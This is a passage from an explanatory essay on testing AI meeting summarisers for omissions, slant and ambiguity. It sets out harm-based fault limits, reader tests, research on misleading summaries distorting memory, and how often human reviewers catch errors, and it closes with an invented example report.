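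The limits also assume that the raters find every error. If they find only 60% of severe errors, the upper limit of 1% becomes 1.7%.

The employer is choosing a system that will write thousands of summaries, and can use a random sample to estimate how many will be faulty. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, objects that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document, because a judgement about one document does not generalise to others. This is a fair warning about individual records, since the personnel officer can't tell from a 1% limit whether Ana's summary is accurate.

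### Why the scores should stay separate

An evaluator could average the scores for support, omission, ambiguity and slant, but the average would hide the faults that matter most. Consider two invented summarisers, with each score showing the percentage of summaries that pass:

| Summariser | Support | Omission | Ambiguity | Slant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 99 | 97 | 70 | 94 | 90 |
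| Q | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Summariser P rarely invents or omits anything, so it might be the better choice for routine planning meetings. But in 30% of summaries it chooses one reading of an ambiguous remark without noting the ambiguity, which makes it a poor choice for complaints. Averaging the scores lets a good score make up for a dangerously bad one, as when Ontario's scoring rules allowed an AI scribe with a score of zero for accuracy to qualify.

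### Setting limits by harm

A limit should depend on how much harm a fault could do. The scale that Taylor and colleagues used covers only clinical danger, so this one adds harm to a speaker's position:

| Score | Severe fault | Moderate fault |
|---|---|---|
| Support | "Ana withdrew her complaint" | Ben's conditional apology becomes a plain one |
| Omission | Ana's lost sleep is missing | Ben's proposal to end is missing |
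| Ambiguity | "I suppose" becomes "both agreed" | "I suppose" becomes "reluctantly let the matter drop" |
| Slant | The wording makes readers disbelieve Ana | Ben gets noticeably more space than Ana |

The grades depend on the purpose. If Ben's apology were the main issue in a legal case, dropping his "if" would be severe. Two clinicians graded different findings using the written definitions that Fox and colleagues used. They gave the expected grade in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

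The employer might set a limit of 2% for each type of severe fault and 10% for each type of moderate fault. It can choose these limits by working out how many people each rate would affect. With 30 disputed meetings a month, a 2% rate means that about seven people a year would have minutes containing a given type of severe fault. Whether that is acceptable is a value judgement, but the employer should at least know how often its present minutes contain the same fault.

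The upper limit of the estimate, not the observed rate, has to fall below the maximum. With 300 meetings and a 2% maximum, a summariser passes with one severe fault (upper limit 1.6%) but fails with two (2.1%). If the summariser has to pass every test, the evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. A summariser whose true rate exceeds the maximum on any one test has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

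### Testing what readers believe and decide

Counting faults doesn't show whether they affect anyone, so the evaluator should also test readers:

1. Write questions before seeing the summaries, such as "Did Ana accept the apology?", "Whose account do you believe?" and "Does this complaint need follow-up?"
2. Assign people at random to read the summary or to hear the full conversation. A third group can read human minutes of the same length.
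3. Ask every group the same questions, and compare the answers.
4. Repeat the test with many conversations, since one summary may be unusually good or bad.

Suppose 70 of 100 listeners say the complaint needs follow-up, but only 40 of 100 readers of Summary A do. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 43. So the summary would probably lead some officers to close a complaint they would have pursued after hearing the meeting.

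Differences this large do occur. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment on hypothetical purchases in which 52.3% of people who read original product reviews said they would buy the product, compared with 83.7% of those who read positive AI summaries.

Reader tests can also reveal slant in summaries that contain no errors. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which AI summaries of history shifted people's opinions even when the facts were accurate.

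Asking readers whether a summary influenced them is much less reliable. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. The summary influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as they said it did. The asylum decision-makers who said that summaries had not affected their decisions could also have underestimated the influence.

### When a summary changes the memory of its reviewer

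Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) found in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* that a misleading summary can distort people's memory of something they saw themselves, so a bad summary could mislead even a reader who attended the conversation.

The researchers first tested how well AI systems summarise video, using two 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised both clips five times, under instructions to be factual and neutral. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision, and that each contained seven to 21 mistakes. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details.

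This part of the study provides little evidence of how often AI systems leave out the main point of a conversation. The source was video, so the models had to recognise what was happening before they could summarise it. The test also used only one prompt and two nearly identical clips.

The memory experiment is more relevant. Khusainov (2026), in the Russian article *Erroneous AI Summaries Can Distort Memories of Events*, reports that 360 US adults began the experiment, 331 finished, and 328 remained after attention checks. Each person watched one of the clips, which showed either a stop sign or a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary that named either the correct sign or the wrong one. The researchers told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Everyone then answered 12 two-choice questions about the original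 video.

| Summary | Participants who remembered the sign correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.6 |
| Misleading | 44.8 |
| Misleading, described as written by AI | 46.3 |
| Misleading, described as written by a person | 43.4 |

The misleading summary lowered accuracy by 38.8 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval is roughly 29 to 48 points. Participants averaged 91.4% on the 11 other questions, so they had not forgotten the whole clip. Knowing that AI had written the summary made no significant difference.

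The result is strong evidence that a wrong detail in a summary affects what people later report, but it is less clear how much of the effect was lost memory. With about 164 people, the difference between 44.8% and 50% could easily be chance, although SmarterArticles calls 44.8% worse than a coin toss. The study had no group without a summary, so it can't show whether some participants never noticed the sign and only learned about it from the text. If some did, the accurate summary helped people, in addition to the misleading one harming them.

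The researchers also put the wrong sign into the summaries deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary AI errors have this effect. A road sign is a simpler detail than the meaning of "I suppose". Still, a nurse who checks an AI draft from memory the next day might come to remember the draft's version of what Ana said.

### How often human reviewers catch errors

Organisations often rely on human review as the main safeguard. The share of faults that reach the final record is:

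Final rate = rate in the drafts × (1 − share that reviewers catch)

If 3% of drafts have a severe omission and reviewers catch 90% of these, 0.3% of final summaries will still have one. If reviewers catch only 30%, the figure is 2.1%. The decision to use the summariser can therefore depend as much on the reviewers as on the software.

Figures on how well human review catches errors differ widely. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes written with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But in the experiment with planted errors that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught only a quarter to a third of omissions and did about as badly with factual errors. Part of the difference could be that misheard words often look wrong on the page, which makes them easier to notice than errors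 in a fluent AI summary.

Neither figure necessarily applies to a busy clinic or personnel office. *From authoring to editing*, on how trainee doctors use AI scribes, points out that review works only if the reviewer is competent and actually does the review, and that published studies of AI scribes measure neither. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. This bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers neglected to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

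*From Process to Evidence* argues that reviewers can find an omission only by redoing the work. In Ana's case, that means listening to the meeting and listing what the minutes should contain. The employer can't do this for every meeting, but it can for a sample and for serious complaints. Even light editing takes time. In one simulation described in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes per draft, which is 90 minutes for 20 visits.

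Some safeguards work better than a general instruction to check. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or misleading. False details impaired their memory and changed how they saw the incident. Actively looking for errors and watching body-camera footage were both "largely effective" at reducing these effects. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, is more cautious and describes the protection as partial.

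Warning labels seem to help less. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, using a misleading AI-written article. A warning about AI lowered people's trust in AI-generated information generally but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas correcting the specific misinformation did. The employer should therefore give reviewers the recording and ask them to look for particular faults, rather than only labelling the summary "written by AI".

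The organisation should also test its reviewers by planting faults in summaries, as the Home Office could do with its decision-makers. If reviewers catch 18 of 60 planted faults, their detection rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 43%.

### The MEDAI-LLM-SUMM checklist

A decision-maker can judge these results only if the evaluator reports how the test worked. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) provides a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries. The checklist has 20 core items and four optional ones, in six sections: clinical validity, model selection, data, quality assessment, safety, and data availability.

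Several items also apply to meeting minutes. Evaluators should publish all prompts, describe how they handled easy and difficult cases, and report 95% intervals. At least two independent experts should review the summaries. A study that uses an LLM judge should name the model and version and report how closely its judgements agree with people's.

Under the checklist, the sample should also be large enough to give an 80% to 90% chance of detecting the expected effect. The employer's 300-meeting test falls short of a similar standard, because a summariser with a true severe-fault rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the maximum, would pass only about 56% of the time. Using about 450 meetings would raise this to roughly 80%.

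Khoruzhaya and colleagues based the checklist on 216 publications, 98% of which cited no reporting standard. Eleven experts, all from one country, then had to agree unanimously on every item. Nobody has yet tested whether different people apply the checklist consistently to real papers. A report can also be complete and still describe a bad summariser. The checklist makes testing a summariser in clinical work optional, although this is probably the most useful evidence for someone deciding whether to use one. It also has no separate items for ambiguity, slant or the speakers' objections, so an evaluator of disputed conversations has to add them.

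### A one-page report

Ana's employer could use the following form. All the results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Minutes for a personnel officer who decides whether a complaint needs action |
| System | Summariser X, version 3.1; prompt attached; 150-word limit |
| Meetings | 300 drawn from all meetings; 300 drawn from disputed or emotional ones |
| Standard | Required content listed from the recording before anyone read a summary |
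| Raters | Two experts per summary, working separately; kappa 0.61 before discussion |
| Maximum | 2% for each type of severe fault; 10% for each type of moderate fault |

| Severe fault | Ordinary: number (upper limit) | Disputed: number (upper limit) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | 0 (1.0%) | 1 (1.6%) | Pass |
| Omission | 1 (1.6%) | 9 (5.2%) | Fails for disputed meetings |
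| Silent choice of reading | 0 (1.0%) | 1 (1.6%) | Pass |
| Slant | 0 (1.0%) | 1 (1.6%) | Pass |

| Other evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Moderate faults | Every type below its maximum in both groups |
| Human minutes of the same disputed meetings | Severe omission in 4 of 300 |
| Reader test, disputed meetings, 200 people per group | 71% of listeners and 62% of summary readers wanted follow-up; difference 9 points (about 0 to 18) |
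| Human review | Reviewers caught 18 of 60 planted severe faults |
| Decision | Use for ordinary meetings and keep the recordings; a person writes the minutes of disputed ones |
| Next test | Before any change of model or prompt takes effect |

Averaged across the four types, the rate of severe faults in disputed meetings is only 1%, so the summariser would have passed if the employer had combined them. It still fails with human review. If reviewers catch 30% of the severe omissions, about 2.1% of the final minutes will still have one, even before allowing for uncertainty in the omission rate or the catch rate.

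The comparison with human minutes is less clear. If no meeting had a severe omission in both versions, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur by chance about 27% of the time, so the employer can't conclude from this test that people do better. It could reasonably run a larger comparison before rejecting the summariser for good. Meanwhile, it needs a rule for meetings that start calmly and turn into a dispute, as Ana and Ben's might have done. The simplest rule is to let either participant ask for a person to write the minutes from the recording.
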